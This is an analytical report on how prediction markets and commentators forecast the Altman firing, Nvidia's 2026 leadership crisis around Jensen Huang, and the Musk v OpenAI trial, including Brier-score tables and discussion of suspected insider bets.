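Commentators had the same trouble as traders in separating inference from gossip. In Marcus's hostile retelling, Kara Swisher, a technology journalist with excellent contacts, presented the firing as a palace coup over a difference of opinion. He says she held to this view more firmly as the crisis went on, and admits that for a while she nearly convinced him. Her contacts let her report quickly, but in those first days Altman's supporters were talking freely and the directors were not. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) described how the board's silence left a vacuum in which Silicon Valley's investors rallied to Altman.

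Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, warned readers in his first long post not to pretend to know more than they did, and mostly compiled a timeline of facts. This kept him from committing to the wrong theory, although readers who wanted an explanation had to wait. He was similarly careful the following year when he covered Toner's interview in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, noting that Paul Graham's apparent friendship with Altman could make Graham's account of the Y Combinator episode either more or less credible.

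Gwern Branwen offered the most ambitious explanation, building on the *New York Times* report of Altman's quarrel with Toner. In his view, the six-member board was evenly split, so neither camp could appoint new directors. Altman thought Sutskever was on his side. If he could push Toner out, his camp would have a majority and could fill the empty seats with allies. But by Branwen's account, Sutskever had changed sides, which briefly gave the other camp four votes, and they used them to fire Altman before he could win Sutskever back.

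Another forum user asked why the directors who fired Altman had been in such a hurry, since Toner would have survived a vote to remove her by four to two with Sutskever's support, and the vote would have been tied without it. Branwen replied that neither side wanted a formal vote because calling one would turn a polite disagreement into open conflict. He thought Altman was trying to get Toner to leave without a vote.

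The deposition supports much of this. Sutskever had also been counting votes while he waited for Altman's friends on the board to leave. His earlier support for removing Toner gave Altman reason to see him as an ally. He also took care to keep the memo from Altman, which fits Branwen's explanation of the secrecy and the rush.

Branwen was wrong about when Sutskever turned against Altman. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that, shortly before the firing, Sutskever saw OpenAI executives discussing the need to cut ties with effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI risk. Branwen suggested that this turned Sutskever against Altman about two days before the vote. By his own account, Sutskever had doubts at least a year earlier. Altman's supposed plan to take over the board is unproven. The vote counts are consistent with such a plan, but also with Altman simply being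 angry with a director for praising a competitor.

Branwen drew his best inference from a much smaller clue, the wording of a December report in *Time* that senior leaders had complained to the board. He noticed that it seemed to rule out Sutskever as the source of the complaints. He wondered whether Murati was one of those leaders, since that would explain why the directors had trusted her to take over and why she hadn't warned Altman. At the time, the public knew her as the interim chief executive who had tried to bring Altman back. Almost two years later, the deposition showed that she had supplied most of the evidence against him.

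## What did Nvidia's leadership crisis of November 2026 add?

Nvidia makes many of the chips that AI developers use to train their models, but it is not an AI developer itself. This report includes it because its chief executive, like Altman, left and returned within two weeks, and the forecasts are easier to check in his case. Traders bet far more money than they had on Altman. Nvidia's shares are also publicly traded, so investors revalued the company at each turn, and it announced the return in a dated and timed regulatory filing.

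### From the admission to the reinstatement

On Sunday 8 November 2026, Nvidia announced an investigation into its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had admitted to an affair with a businesswoman whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspected of spying for China. Kalshi and Polymarket quickly listed contracts on his future after the admission, so, as at OpenAI, their prices can't show whether anyone saw the crisis coming.

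*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that Polymarket's price on Monday afternoon implied a 16% chance of Nvidia announcing Huang's exit by the end of the year. He resigned on Thursday 12 November, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive.

Traders expected another insider to get the permanent job. *Betting markets see a longtime Nvidia insider as the favorite* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that Kalshi traders gave Ian Buck, who ran the company's high-performance computing division, a 37% chance. They gave Kress 19% and Rene Haas, head of the British chip designer Arm, 9%.

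A campaign to bring Huang back started almost at once. Two investment firms with large holdings asked the board to keep his return open as an option, and a petition gathered nearly 180,000 signatures, of which nearly 9,000 reportedly came from Nvidia employees. The *Financial Times* reported that he had discussed a comeback with people close to him. Pringle (2026), in *Nvidia stock teeters again*, collected these hints on 16 November, when Polymarket traders saw a 12% chance of his return by the end of the year and a 40% chance by the end of 2027. (A headline on the article wrongly turned the second figure into 40% of bettors.)

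*Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11%* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that by the evening of Sunday 22 November, Buck's price on Polymarket had fallen to about 13% and Huang's was about 11%. That night President Donald Trump publicly called on Nvidia to reinstate Huang. The company's filing announcing his reinstatement became public at 8:57 a.m. on Monday.

The table gives a Brier score for each price (lower is better). All times are Eastern.

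| Time | Latest public news | Forecast | Brier score | Nvidia shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 November, afternoon | Nvidia is investigating Huang | Polymarket: 16% that Nvidia announces his exit by year-end | 0.71 | Down nearly 10% since the morning |
| Thursday 12 November | Huang has resigned | Kalshi: 37% that Buck is next | 0.14 | Down about 5%, to about $165 |
| Saturday 14 November | Supporters want him back | Polymarket: 11% that he returns by year-end | 0.80 | Closed |
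| Monday 16 November, morning | Huang has discussed a return | Polymarket: 12% that he returns by year-end | 0.77 | Just over $158 |
| Sunday 22 November, evening | No successor yet | Polymarket: 11% that Huang is next | 0.79 | Closed |
| Monday 23 November, 8:55 a.m. | Trump has called for his return | Kalshi: 17% that Huang is next | 0.69 | Not yet open for regular trading |
| Monday 23 November, after the filing | Nvidia has reinstated him | Polymarket: 97% that Huang is next | 0.00 | Up 34.8% by mid-morning |

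More than $11 million had traded on the three contracts that Grigera Naón examined after the return, nearly all of it on Polymarket's succession market. Kalshi's main succession market showed $52.5 million in volume after it resolved. That total may include a lot of buying after the announcement, when the result was no longer in doubt.

### Both turns surprised traders

Monday's price was a bad forecast of Huang's exit. Even the 22% chance that Polymarket traders gave to an announcement by the end of March has a Brier score of 0.61, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get.

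Kalshi's longer-range prices look better but make little sense together. Traders put the chance of his leaving at 33% before July 2027, 52% before January 2028 and 54% before January 2029. These prices implied a 19% chance that he would leave in the second half of 2027 but only a 2% chance that he would leave in all of 2028. About $266,000 had been traded on that market, which evidently wasn't enough to correct the inconsistency.

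Traders had less information on Monday than on Thursday, because more damaging reports about Huang appeared on Wednesday. They put the chance that he would testify before Congress by January at 46% on Monday and about 91% by Thursday. Over the same three days, volume on Polymarket's contract about his exit rose from about $305,000 to more than $22.5 million. Most of the trading therefore happened after the 16% price, and later prices may have been much better forecasts.

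The forecasts of Huang's return are harder to excuse. Traders had ten days to think about it, and the campaign to bring him back was public from the start. Yet they lost confidence during the last full week before he returned, when the price of his contract on Kalshi fell from 18 cents on 16 November to about 11 at Friday's close. An approaching deadline can't explain much of that fall, because the market's ticker points to January 2029.

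They still did better than at least one expert. Dan Ives, a technology stock analyst, wrote on 15 November that he saw "no chance" of Huang returning as chief executive. Read literally, that is a forecast of 0%, which scores 1.00, the worst possible.

Grigera Naón concluded that the markets were "as much in the dark as everyone else". That is a fair description of the Sunday, but it doesn't show that 11% was the wrong price, since events with an 11% chance should happen about one time in nine. The price of Altman's return had also fallen to about 10% before he came back. Two such upsets are weak evidence that traders routinely underrate ousted founders, since both cases are famous because the founder returned. A fair test would include every ousted chief executive whose return traders priced at about 10%, and most of those who stayed away would never have made the news.

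Trump's involvement also surprised traders. On Kalshi, they had given a 20% chance that he would publicly call for Huang's reinstatement before December and a 38% chance before January, for scores of 0.64 and 0.38. After his post, the prices rose only to 74% and 83%, presumably because traders were unsure whether Kalshi would accept its wording as such a call.

### What the share price added

A share price is hard to distort with a small bet, but it reflects many things at once. On 16 November, a Fortune headline linked a 2% fall in Nvidia's shares to reports that Huang was plotting a comeback. When he returned a week later, the shares rose sharply. Investors who welcomed his return are unlikely to have sold because they expected it. The earlier fall probably had another cause, perhaps the earnings report due on 17 November.

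Contract prices help to separate some of these effects. Let $S$ be the share price just before the reinstatement, $p$ the chance of Huang's return, $H$ the value of a share if he returns and $N$ its value if he doesn't. If the share price reflects both possibilities,

$$S=pH+(1-p)N.$$

Kalshi's last price before the filing gives $p=0.17$, and the rise in the shares gives $H=1.348S$. Solving for $N$ gives about $0.93S$. On these figures, investors thought Nvidia was worth about 45% more with Huang than without him.

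That is a lot for one manager, even a founder, and the resignation suggests the figure is too high. If losing him cost that much, and investors had seen only a 16% chance of it going into Thursday, the shares should have dropped by about a quarter. They were down about 5% that morning. Investors had probably come to expect the resignation by Wednesday night. But besides who would run the company, the news of 23 November covered the board's decision that Huang posed no national security risk and the president's support for him, which matters to a company that needs government permission to sell its best chips in China.

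So the share price is a good guide to how much the crisis mattered to investors, but the prediction-market contracts give a cleaner forecast of what would happen. The contracts also had the practical advantage of trading on Sunday, when the decisive events took place and the stock exchange was closed.

### The late trades

Several people made a lot of money by betting on Huang's return shortly before it happened. Some of the trades look suspicious, but a winning bet at long odds isn't evidence of inside knowledge, and all of them may have innocent explanations.

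#### The Sunday purchase on Kalshi

Shalev (2026) reported in *Someone could pocket $261,000 on a Kalshi bet on Huang’s Return* that somebody bought 300,000 contracts on Huang in one second, at 4:10:46 p.m. on Sunday. They cost $39,000, or 13 cents each, and paid out $300,000. Nvidia's filing dates the reinstatement to that Sunday, and Trump said on television that he had persuaded the board that day. Shalev argued that only people around Trump or the board could have known about the reinstatement on Sunday.

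That may be right about who could have known the outcome, but a trader didn't need to know it to bet on it at 13 cents. Under Wolfers and Zitzewitz's formula, a trader with about $283,000 to trade who gave Huang a 25% chance would have bought this many contracts, and so would a trader with about $44,000 who was 90% sure. The size of the purchase is therefore weak evidence of what the buyer knew. The timing is stronger evidence, because the purchase came before Trump's public call that night.

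Shalev also found that buyers put $517,036 into Huang's contract between Friday's close and 8:55 a.m. on Monday, while its price rose from about 11 cents to about 17. Some of that rise may have been an ordinary response to the president's post.

#### The new Polymarket accounts

Bubblemaps, a firm that looks for patterns in public blockchain records, identified 16 Polymarket accounts that bet only on Nvidia and started betting within minutes of receiving money. Five received money on 16 November and 11 on the Monday of Huang's return, hours before the announcement. *‘Suspicious’ Polymarket Accounts Cash In on Sex-Mad CEO’s Return* (Verbalaitis, 2026) cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s figure of more than $340,000 for their combined winnings. The Defiant's *Bubblemaps Flags Bets Ahead of Huang’s Nvidia Return* (2026) gives a figure of about $350,000 and adds that public records confirm individual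 bets but don't establish access to inside information.

Soon after 2 a.m. on Monday, one account began betting that Huang would return. It spent nearly $2,700 on contracts for a return by the end of November, at 3 cents each, and by the end of December, at 10 cents each. It made roughly $47,000.

The timing could reflect a tip, but it also fits public information, because Trump had called for Huang's reinstatement in a post a few hours earlier. The November contract seems to have been slow to reflect this. Polymarket's page for the contract showed 5.8% on 14 November, with about 16 days left. The shrinking time alone would have brought the price down to about 3% by the early hours of the 23rd, which was the actual price. Anyone who had read the post could have seen that the contract was underpriced.

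The grouping of the accounts is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Verbalaitis notes that Bubblemaps linked them by similar trading patterns and had no evidence of payments between them. The firm also published its analysis after the result, when attention was on the winners. New accounts that bet only on Buck or Haas and lost would have attracted little interest. The *Journal* could not identify the people behind the 16 accounts, so we don't have their explanation.

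#### The call for an investigation

On 24 November the consumer group Public Citizen published *Prediction Market Bets on Huang’s Reinstatement at Nvidia Must Be Investigated*, which is a campaign group's request and not an official finding. Raw Story's *'Time to shut them down'* (2026) describes two of the accounts the group named. One had been idle for almost a year before betting roughly $18,000 that Nvidia would not announce a successor by the end of the year, and it cashed out for more than $128,000. The other bet over $20,000 on the same outcome and over $8,000 on Huang's return by 31 December, and received around $200,000 in total.

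A bet that Nvidia would not name a successor by New Year could also win if the board was slow to choose one. Seven weeks would have been a short time to replace the founder of one of the world's most valuable companies, so a person could reasonably have made that bet without expecting Huang to return. "Maybe these bettors just got lucky, while others lost out," said Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, but he thought the timing justified an investigation. He also wants to shut the prediction markets down.

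Another case from the same month shows why such suspicions need checking. The *New York Times* had questioned a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate races, but Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, found that the trader's wider history suggested other explanations. That check is of little use for the 16 Nvidia accounts, which were too new to have a history.

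#### Edwin Dorsey's explanation

The best-known winner, Edwin Dorsey, made $927,769 from Huang's return. Dorsey is a 28-year-old former hedge-fund worker who traded on Kalshi as "Kenobi". According to TheFutureParty's *Kalshi’s Kenobi Reveals Himself* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, he explained that he bet heavily after noticing that Nvidia executives looked displeased in photographs from a company meeting about Huang's removal, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed to soften towards Huang in television interviews.

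Both clues were public. Bessent's starting point can be checked in a Fortune headline of 15 November, which quoted him as saying that at a bank "a lot of the executives would be removed". Neither clue is strong, and unhappy faces at such a meeting could have many explanations. But at a price between 11 and 17 cents, Dorsey needed only to believe that Huang's chances were somewhat better than one in six.

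Dorsey also has a record apart from Nvidia. He used to run a newsletter that investigated companies, and Hindustan Times' *Kalshi trader ‘Kenobi’ makes nearly $2 million, scores $928K from Nvidia bet* (2026) puts his Kalshi earnings at nearly $2 million. About half of that came from this one event, so the total is weaker evidence of steady skill than if it had been spread over many bets. He is starting a newsletter about prediction markets, which gives him a reason to present his win as the result of careful reading, though no public evidence contradicts his account.

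In December, CBS News' *Kalshi trader won $927,000 predicting Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* reported that the trader was now betting on Huang to keep his job, while Nvidia's shares were falling and Congress was still examining the scandal. This forecast will be a clearer test than his last one because he has announced it in advance.

### What more money improved

Polymarket's succession market drew about 30 times as much money as its 2023 contract on Altman's return, which made prices harder for a single trader to move. One trader's $30,000 bet on Altman was about 8% of that contract's final total, but would have been about 0.3% of the succession market's.

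Prices were also closer across markets. Early on the Monday of his return, the price for Huang was about 19% on Polymarket and 17% on Kalshi. His return was priced at about 16% in a smaller Kalshi contract, with less than $100,000 in volume, on whether Nvidia would hire from inside or outside. Traders can copy a price from a busy market into a quiet one, or profit from the difference if nobody else has. Some inconsistency remained, though. At 5 a.m. the small contract's prices were about 57% for an outside hire and 33% for an internal one, which added up to roughly 106% with Huang's return.

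The extra money did not produce a better forecast on the eve of the return. Polymarket's 11% scored 0.79, compared with 0.81 for its worst reported price on Altman. The close agreement between the exchanges mostly showed that their traders were using the same public information. Few of them could have known what the board was discussing that Sunday.

A busy market can even make informed trading, if there is any, harder for outsiders to notice. Over half a million dollars of buying moved Huang's price on Kalshi by about six cents. At 8:55 on Monday morning, two minutes before the filing became public, the price implied a 17% chance, slightly lower than a week earlier.

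## Did forecasts do better when disputes were fought in public?

Forecasts improved during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kalshi traders at first thought Musk would probably win, but by the end they thought he would probably lose, and he did. Their first forecasts were poor even though the evidence was public and most legal analysts had doubted his case from the start.

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business and enriching themselves. He asked the court to remove both men and have up to $150 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit. The jury was only advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had the final say. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's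 lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge agreed and dismissed the case.

### How the price moved

The market price of a Musk win against OpenAI had already swung widely before anyone testified. Capital Brief's *Is Elon Musk winning his court fight over OpenAI?* put his chances on prediction markets at 67.3% in January. By early March, Solflare's *Will Elon win his case against OpenAI?* showed Kalshi's contract at 40%. According to Semafor, the price was 58% when the trial began and nearly 20% on the Friday after closing arguments.

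Several observers recorded prices in between. Gallagher (2026), writing for Kalshi's news site, covered Musk's first day as a witness, and the betting newsletter The 7 Oracles noted two prices from his second day. Most of the other prices come from Octagon AI, a site that tracks Kalshi's markets, in *Will Elon win his case against OpenAI?* (2026) and a later page (Octagon AI, 2026). A lower Brier score means a more accurate forecast, and times are Eastern.

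| Date in 2026 | Latest public event | Kalshi price for a Musk win | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | The trial is due in late April | 40% | 0.16 |
| 26 April | Jury selection starts the next day | 56%, up from 44% | 0.31 |
| 28 April, afternoon | Musk has begun testifying | 53.5%, down from about 61% | 0.29 |
| 29 April, 4:17 a.m. | Musk is due back in court | 67% | 0.45 |
| 29 April, 5:45 p.m. | OpenAI's lawyer has cross-examined him | 48% | 0.23 |
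| 2 May | Musk finished testifying two days earlier | 37%, down from 50% | 0.14 |
| 4 May | A filing shows he sought a deal before the trial | 48%, up from 38% | 0.23 |
| 6 May | The trial continues | 40% | 0.16 |
| 15 May | Lawyers made closing arguments the day before | About 20%, down from 31% | 0.04 |

Some of these moves closely followed events in court. Musk's price fell about eight points in a few hours while he testified on the Tuesday, and 19 points over the Wednesday, when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him combatively. It fell again after closing arguments.

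Other moves are harder to tie to evidence. The jump on Sunday 26 April and the fall on Saturday 2 May both came when the court was closed. Eric Zitzewitz, one of the economists behind the pricing formula used earlier, told CNBC that traders were following the press coverage, according to Briefs' *Musk's Odds Of Beating OpenAI Just Dropped 20 Points On Kalshi* (2026). That could explain why the odds fell on a Saturday.

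Briefs also suggests that traders had reason to doubt Musk after a filing showed he had texted Brockman just before the trial about a deal. But Musk's price rose ten points on 4 May, the date a Manifold commenter gave for the filing. Perhaps traders thought a settlement had become more likely, since one that paid Musk would count as a win. The price was back at 38% the next day, so the rise may have been noise.

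Swings like these look erratic, but they were no larger than a fair price should produce. If every price $p_t$ is the best available estimate, nobody can predict the next move from the last one. The squared moves from the opening price $p_0$ to the final outcome, 0 or 1, should then add up on average to

$$E\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right]=p_0(1-p_0).$$

From an opening price of 60%, that comes to 0.24. The reported prices from 28 April onwards, including the drop to zero at the verdict, give about 0.17. Smaller, unreported moves would raise the total, and one trial is a weak test. Still, there is no clear sign that traders overreacted, and their opening price was the larger problem.

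### Traders and lawyers

In the first week of Elon Musk's trial against OpenAI, Jeremy Kahn reported that most legal analysts thought Musk's case was weak and expected him to lose (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Some had been sceptical for much longer. In March 2025 the law professor Geeta Kohli Tewari told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from converting into a for-profit company.

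The analysts didn't give a number, but if "likely to lose" meant a 30% chance of winning, their forecast scores 0.09, against 0.36 for Kalshi's 60%. The difference in score is big, but it is only modest evidence that the analysts were better forecasters. Their assumed 70% chance of a Musk defeat was 1.75 times the market's 40%, so someone who had thought the two equally credible should now favour the analysts by only 1.75 to 1.

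Traders had a reasonable argument for starting near 50%. The 7 Oracles, written by someone who used to look for cases for the television channel CourtTV, pointed out that most lawsuits end before a trial. When one side has a much stronger case, the other usually gives in, so the disputes that reach a jury tend to be close. But this reasoning holds only if both sides mainly want a good result in court. Kahn had long assumed that Musk's aim was the lawsuit itself, and a billionaire suing a competitor may well take a weak case to a verdict.

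The newsletter advised readers to buy Musk contracts at close to 50 cents. It predicted that jurors would sympathise with a man who presented himself as humanity's protector against AI, and its plan was to sell if favourable headlines pushed the price to 75 or 80. A trader with that plan is partly betting on how other traders will react to the news. Such bets can keep the price far from lawyers' assessment of the case, at least until the verdict is close.

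Published predictions were mixed too. Improve the News' *Will Elon Musk Win in Court Against OpenAI?* (2026) collected dated statements, including five from outsiders who expected Musk to lose and two from people who expected him to win. One of those two, posting as WallStreetMav, wrote on 8 May that the only question was how much money Musk would get. The collection can't show how accurate commentators were in general, because few gave probabilities and nobody knows how many other predictions it left out.

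Automated forecasters did no better as a group. Octagon AI's model gave Musk a 72.4% chance of winning on 28 April, for a score of 0.52, when the market's price was 60%. By 16 May the model was at 16.2% and the market at 21%, yet the site's summary described Musk as the favorite in both. On Manifold, an account marked as a bot estimated 20% at the start of the trial, which was far better than Kalshi's price. Eight days later the account posted that OpenAI's argument about the filing deadline had become stronger, but raised its estimate to 35%.

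### What counted as a win

The verdict came quickly but left several questions undecided. Swift and Miller (2026), in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, report that jurors found Musk had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he sued. They therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a charity. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they didn't reach the claim that Microsoft had helped, or OpenAI's argument that Musk's own behaviour should count against him.

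Accrue's *Will Elon Musk win his case against Sam Altman?* reproduces the Polymarket rules that defined what traders were betting on. Musk counted as the winner if he received a larger net award than the other side. If neither side came out ahead on money, the result depended on who had prevailed on the claims seeking the most relief. A settlement with a disclosed payment to Musk also counted as a win, but a hung jury or a procedural dismissal did not. Appeals didn't count, so his lawyer's promise to appeal didn't affect the result. Kalshi's *CASEWIN*, its general terms for contracts on court cases, is nearly identical.

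A simple model shows how far such a price can be from a judgement on OpenAI's conduct. Let $s$ be the chance of a settlement that pays Musk, $t$ the chance that the court finds he sued in time, and $m$ the chance that it then sides with him on the substance. The chance of a win is

$$P=s+(1-s)\,t\,m.$$

Suppose a trader thought there was a 5% chance of a settlement, a 50% chance that Musk had met the deadline, and a 60% chance that he would win on the substance. She would have priced the contract at 33.5%, roughly the price Briefs reported for Kalshi's contract on 2 May. She could therefore have bet against Musk while thinking that OpenAI had probably done what he accused it of. The final price forecast the outcome of the case well, but neither the price nor the verdict is evidence that OpenAI kept its promises.

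The newsletter The 7 Oracles told readers that a deal giving $50 million to OpenAI's charity would count as a Musk win. But both exchanges' rules refer to a payment to Musk, and he had asked for any money to go to the charity. On a plain reading, such a deal would not have counted, and readers who bet on Musk would have lost.

Manifold users had even more trouble with definitions. In early May, Manifold's *Outcome of Musk v OpenAI?* (2026) offered five outcomes, including a full defence win at 39% and a procedural ending at 4%. The verdict arguably fits both, since a defence win required that nobody be found liable and a procedural ending required that the case end without a ruling on its substance. The 4% forecast scores almost 0 if the result counts as a defence win and 0.92 if it counts as a procedural ending.

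In the same market, traders put Musk's chance of winning at 32% and the chance of a settlement at 24%. Around that time, Manifold's *Will Elon Musk win his case against Sam Altman?* (2026) stood at 47%. Its rules counted a settlement as a win if it amounted to a "material victory" for Musk. That rule would explain the difference if traders expected about five in eight settlements to qualify. The prices could also differ because the second market was small, with only Ṁ6,500 in bets.

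Even real-money exchanges can disagree about what happened. The law firm Steptoe describes contracts on who would perform at the Super Bowl half-time show, where the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics without audibly singing. Polymarket counted this as a performance, while Kalshi read its rules more conservatively. The Musk verdict should not, in principle, have caused such a disagreement, because a dismissal for suing too late was a loss for him under both exchanges' rules.

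The two exchanges' rules were so similar that their prices should have stayed close, and the limited evidence suggests they did. Struct showed Polymarket at 43% at some point before 12 May, and Kalshi was at 40% on 6 May. Struct also counted 2,149 traders on the Polymarket contract, nearly ten times as many as had bet on Altman's return in 2023.

### Why a courtroom suits traders better than a boardroom

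In a courtroom, everyone can learn the evidence at about the same time. Each side also pays skilled people to find flaws in the other's case and point them out in public. Traders who misjudge a case have weeks to correct themselves, and they know roughly when the decision will come. In November 2023, by contrast, only four directors knew the useful facts, and they had no reason to share them.

Lawsuits also make it easy to start a market early. Musk first sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, in a California state court. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification Regarding the Initial Listing* (2024) shows that the exchange certified a contract on that suit four days later. This was possible because a lawsuit has named parties and a specific request that a judge will grant or refuse. The contract on the later federal case opened in January 2026, three months before the trial, so there is a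 real-money record of what traders thought beforehand, unlike with Altman's firing.

An early forecast still needs a sensible deadline. *In Musk v. Altman, will a federal court issue any relief* (Oiram18, 2024), a question on Good Judgment Open, where volunteers forecast without betting, stood at 10.6% in November 2024. It covered only relief granted before 4 April 2026, more than three weeks before the trial began, so the low figure is not evidence of better judgment than Kalshi's 60%. Forecasters could have been right about the question while badly misjudging what a jury would do.

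Parts of the trial were private too. Musk approached Brockman before the first witness testified, but the public learned of it only from the later filing. If the two men had agreed on a payment to Musk, traders holding his contract would have been paid, and anyone who knew about the talks would have had an advantage over people who only followed the hearings. The jury also deliberated in secret, but so briefly that traders had little time to speculate.

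Kalshi's price of about 20% before the verdict scored 0.04. Its last price before Altman's return scored 0.06, and its last price before Huang's scored 0.69. We would expect this order if public evidence helps, but the first two scores are nearly the same, and a price of 20% should favor the correct outcome four times out of five anyway. At the start of the trial, traders had months of public filings to read but did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

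A lawsuit is also about as public as a dispute at an AI developer can get. This comparison leaves out forecasts of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic's decision that February to drop a unilateral commitment to pause, and the Commerce Department's action that June, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Those forecasts may have gone differently. For example, a company can rewrite its safety policy without a hearing, just as OpenAI's directors could fire Altman without one.

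## Do insiders' bets reveal what is happening inside AI companies?

Some people inside AI companies seem to bet on what they know, and OpenAI has fired an employee for doing so. The known bets mostly concerned product launches and announcements. None gave the public early notice of a safety failure or of a plan to remove an AI developer's chief executive.

Prices during Altman's removal mostly followed news reports and public letters. An insider's bet is the most direct way for a market to reveal a hidden event, because it can move the price before the information becomes public.

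### How one informed bet moves a price

Roytburg (2026), in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*, credits the economist Robin Hanson with helping to develop the market scoring rule, which many prediction markets use. It works like an automatic dealer that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. In the best-known version, pushing the price of a one-dollar contract up from $p_0$ to $p_1$ costs

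$$b\,\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1},$$

where $b$ is a sum of money that measures the market's liquidity. Suppose $b$ is $5,000 and a contract on a chief executive's dismissal trades at 2 cents. A director who knows about a planned firing could push the price to 20 cents for about $1,015. She would make about $11,500 if the firing went ahead. On exchanges where people trade directly with one another, she would get a similar effect by buying up the cheapest offers.

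The same $1,015 from somebody with a baseless hunch would move the price just as far. Other traders therefore have to judge how much more likely such a purchase is when a firing is planned than when it isn't:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{purchase}\mid\text{firing planned})}{P(\text{purchase}\mid\text{no firing planned})}$$

If a trader's purchase is 30 times as likely when a firing is planned as when none is, a 2% chance of a firing rises to 38%, and other traders should buy too. If it is only three times as likely, because people often make odd bets in that market, the chance rises to about 6%. The others should then sell to her until the price falls most of the way back. This may suit her, since she can keep buying at a low price.

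### The market on the extinction statement

Traders had this problem in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety was collecting signatures for its statement on AI and human extinction. On 20 May, the Manifold user Quinesweeper opened three markets on whether another well-recognised statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. The May market started at 50%, and traders who had seen no sign of a statement quickly bid it down to 10%.

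On the first day only one person, Firstuserhere, bet on yes. His bets were worth about Ṁ300 each, or $3, enough to cause visible spikes in such a thin market, but other traders pushed the price back down each time. He suspected a statement was coming but did not yet know when. Quinesweeper started buying the next day. Some users suspected inside information was behind the bets, while others worried that a newcomer betting on his own market was planning to declare a false result. Manifold's staff promised to correct the outcome if he did.

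The centre privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. He sold his shares, which made the price dip just as the evidence for a statement was getting stronger. Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets, so he hid some comments and removed the market from public listings. This made people more curious. By then another user, Hyperion, had seen the statement's text, signatories and release date, and had told two friends. All three bet heavily on yes.

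The insiders then made the price harder to interpret. They filled the comments with copied text and memes, which led some traders to conclude that people were buying "yes" shares as a joke. A few insiders also agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying shares cheaply. The price settled at around 50%, and anyone looking only at the price would have thought that nobody knew the answer.

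Jack, one of the site's best forecasters, did much better by watching who was buying. He was 95% sure somebody had inside information. He also noticed that Firstuserhere would pay up to 90% in the June and July markets but for a long time only 30% or 40% in the May one. Jack reasonably inferred that the statement was real but its date was uncertain. On 29 May he put the chance of publication by the end of the month at 55%, but he bet against it because the price made that the better bet. The centre published the statement the next day, and he lost a sizeable sum but won part of it back in the other two markets.

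The price was still only 59% shortly before publication, which gives a Brier score of 0.17 (lower is better). That is better than a 50% forecast would have scored, but by less than one might expect when several traders knew the answer. The last jump, to 92%, came from Katja Grace, an AI researcher who had signed the statement. She bet only after it was online, so her trade revealed no inside information.

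Several outsiders worked out a week or more in advance that a statement was coming. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, was unhappy about the risk that it would reach the press before his team had prepared. But the insiders wanted to win mana, and the best way to do that was to keep the price wrong for as long as possible, which is more discouraging for outsiders hoping to learn secrets from prices.

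### Real-money bets on OpenAI and Google

*Wired* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* summarises that report and an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data firm. The firm flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets (trading accounts) as suggesting inside knowledge of OpenAI. Many were bets on when OpenAI would release products such as the video generator Sora and the language model GPT-5.

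The most striking group of wallets appeared in 2025, in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. Thirteen wallets with no previous activity bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date, an average of nearly $24,000 each. So many new wallets betting the same way are much stronger evidence of insider betting than one lucky winner. However, they may all belong to one person, and a rumour about the launch could also have attracted new accounts.

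It is not known whether the dismissed employee owned any of these wallets. OpenAI has not publicly named the employee or released details of the trades, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026).

Suspicious bets on launches continued after the browser's release. Drew, in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, found that a handful of accounts had bet on OpenAI releasing a new language model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made a total of over $13,000.

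The largest case concerns Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, though the bets had nothing to do with AI models. In May 2026 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer, with using confidential search data to bet on Google's annual list of top searches. He risked about $2.75 million over seven weeks and made about $1.2 million, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. One bet was that the singer d4vd would be the year's most searched person. Polymarket's traders put the chance near zero, according to the complaint as reported by Fortune (2026). Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* reports that Spagnuolo's lawyers have told the judge they are considering several defences.

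If the allegations are true, a Google engineer who knew the rankings in advance bet millions on them, yet the public still learned them from Google. Outsiders suspected an insider as early as December 2025 (Edelstein, 2026, *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case*), but by then the account had already profited.

### How researchers look for informed trading

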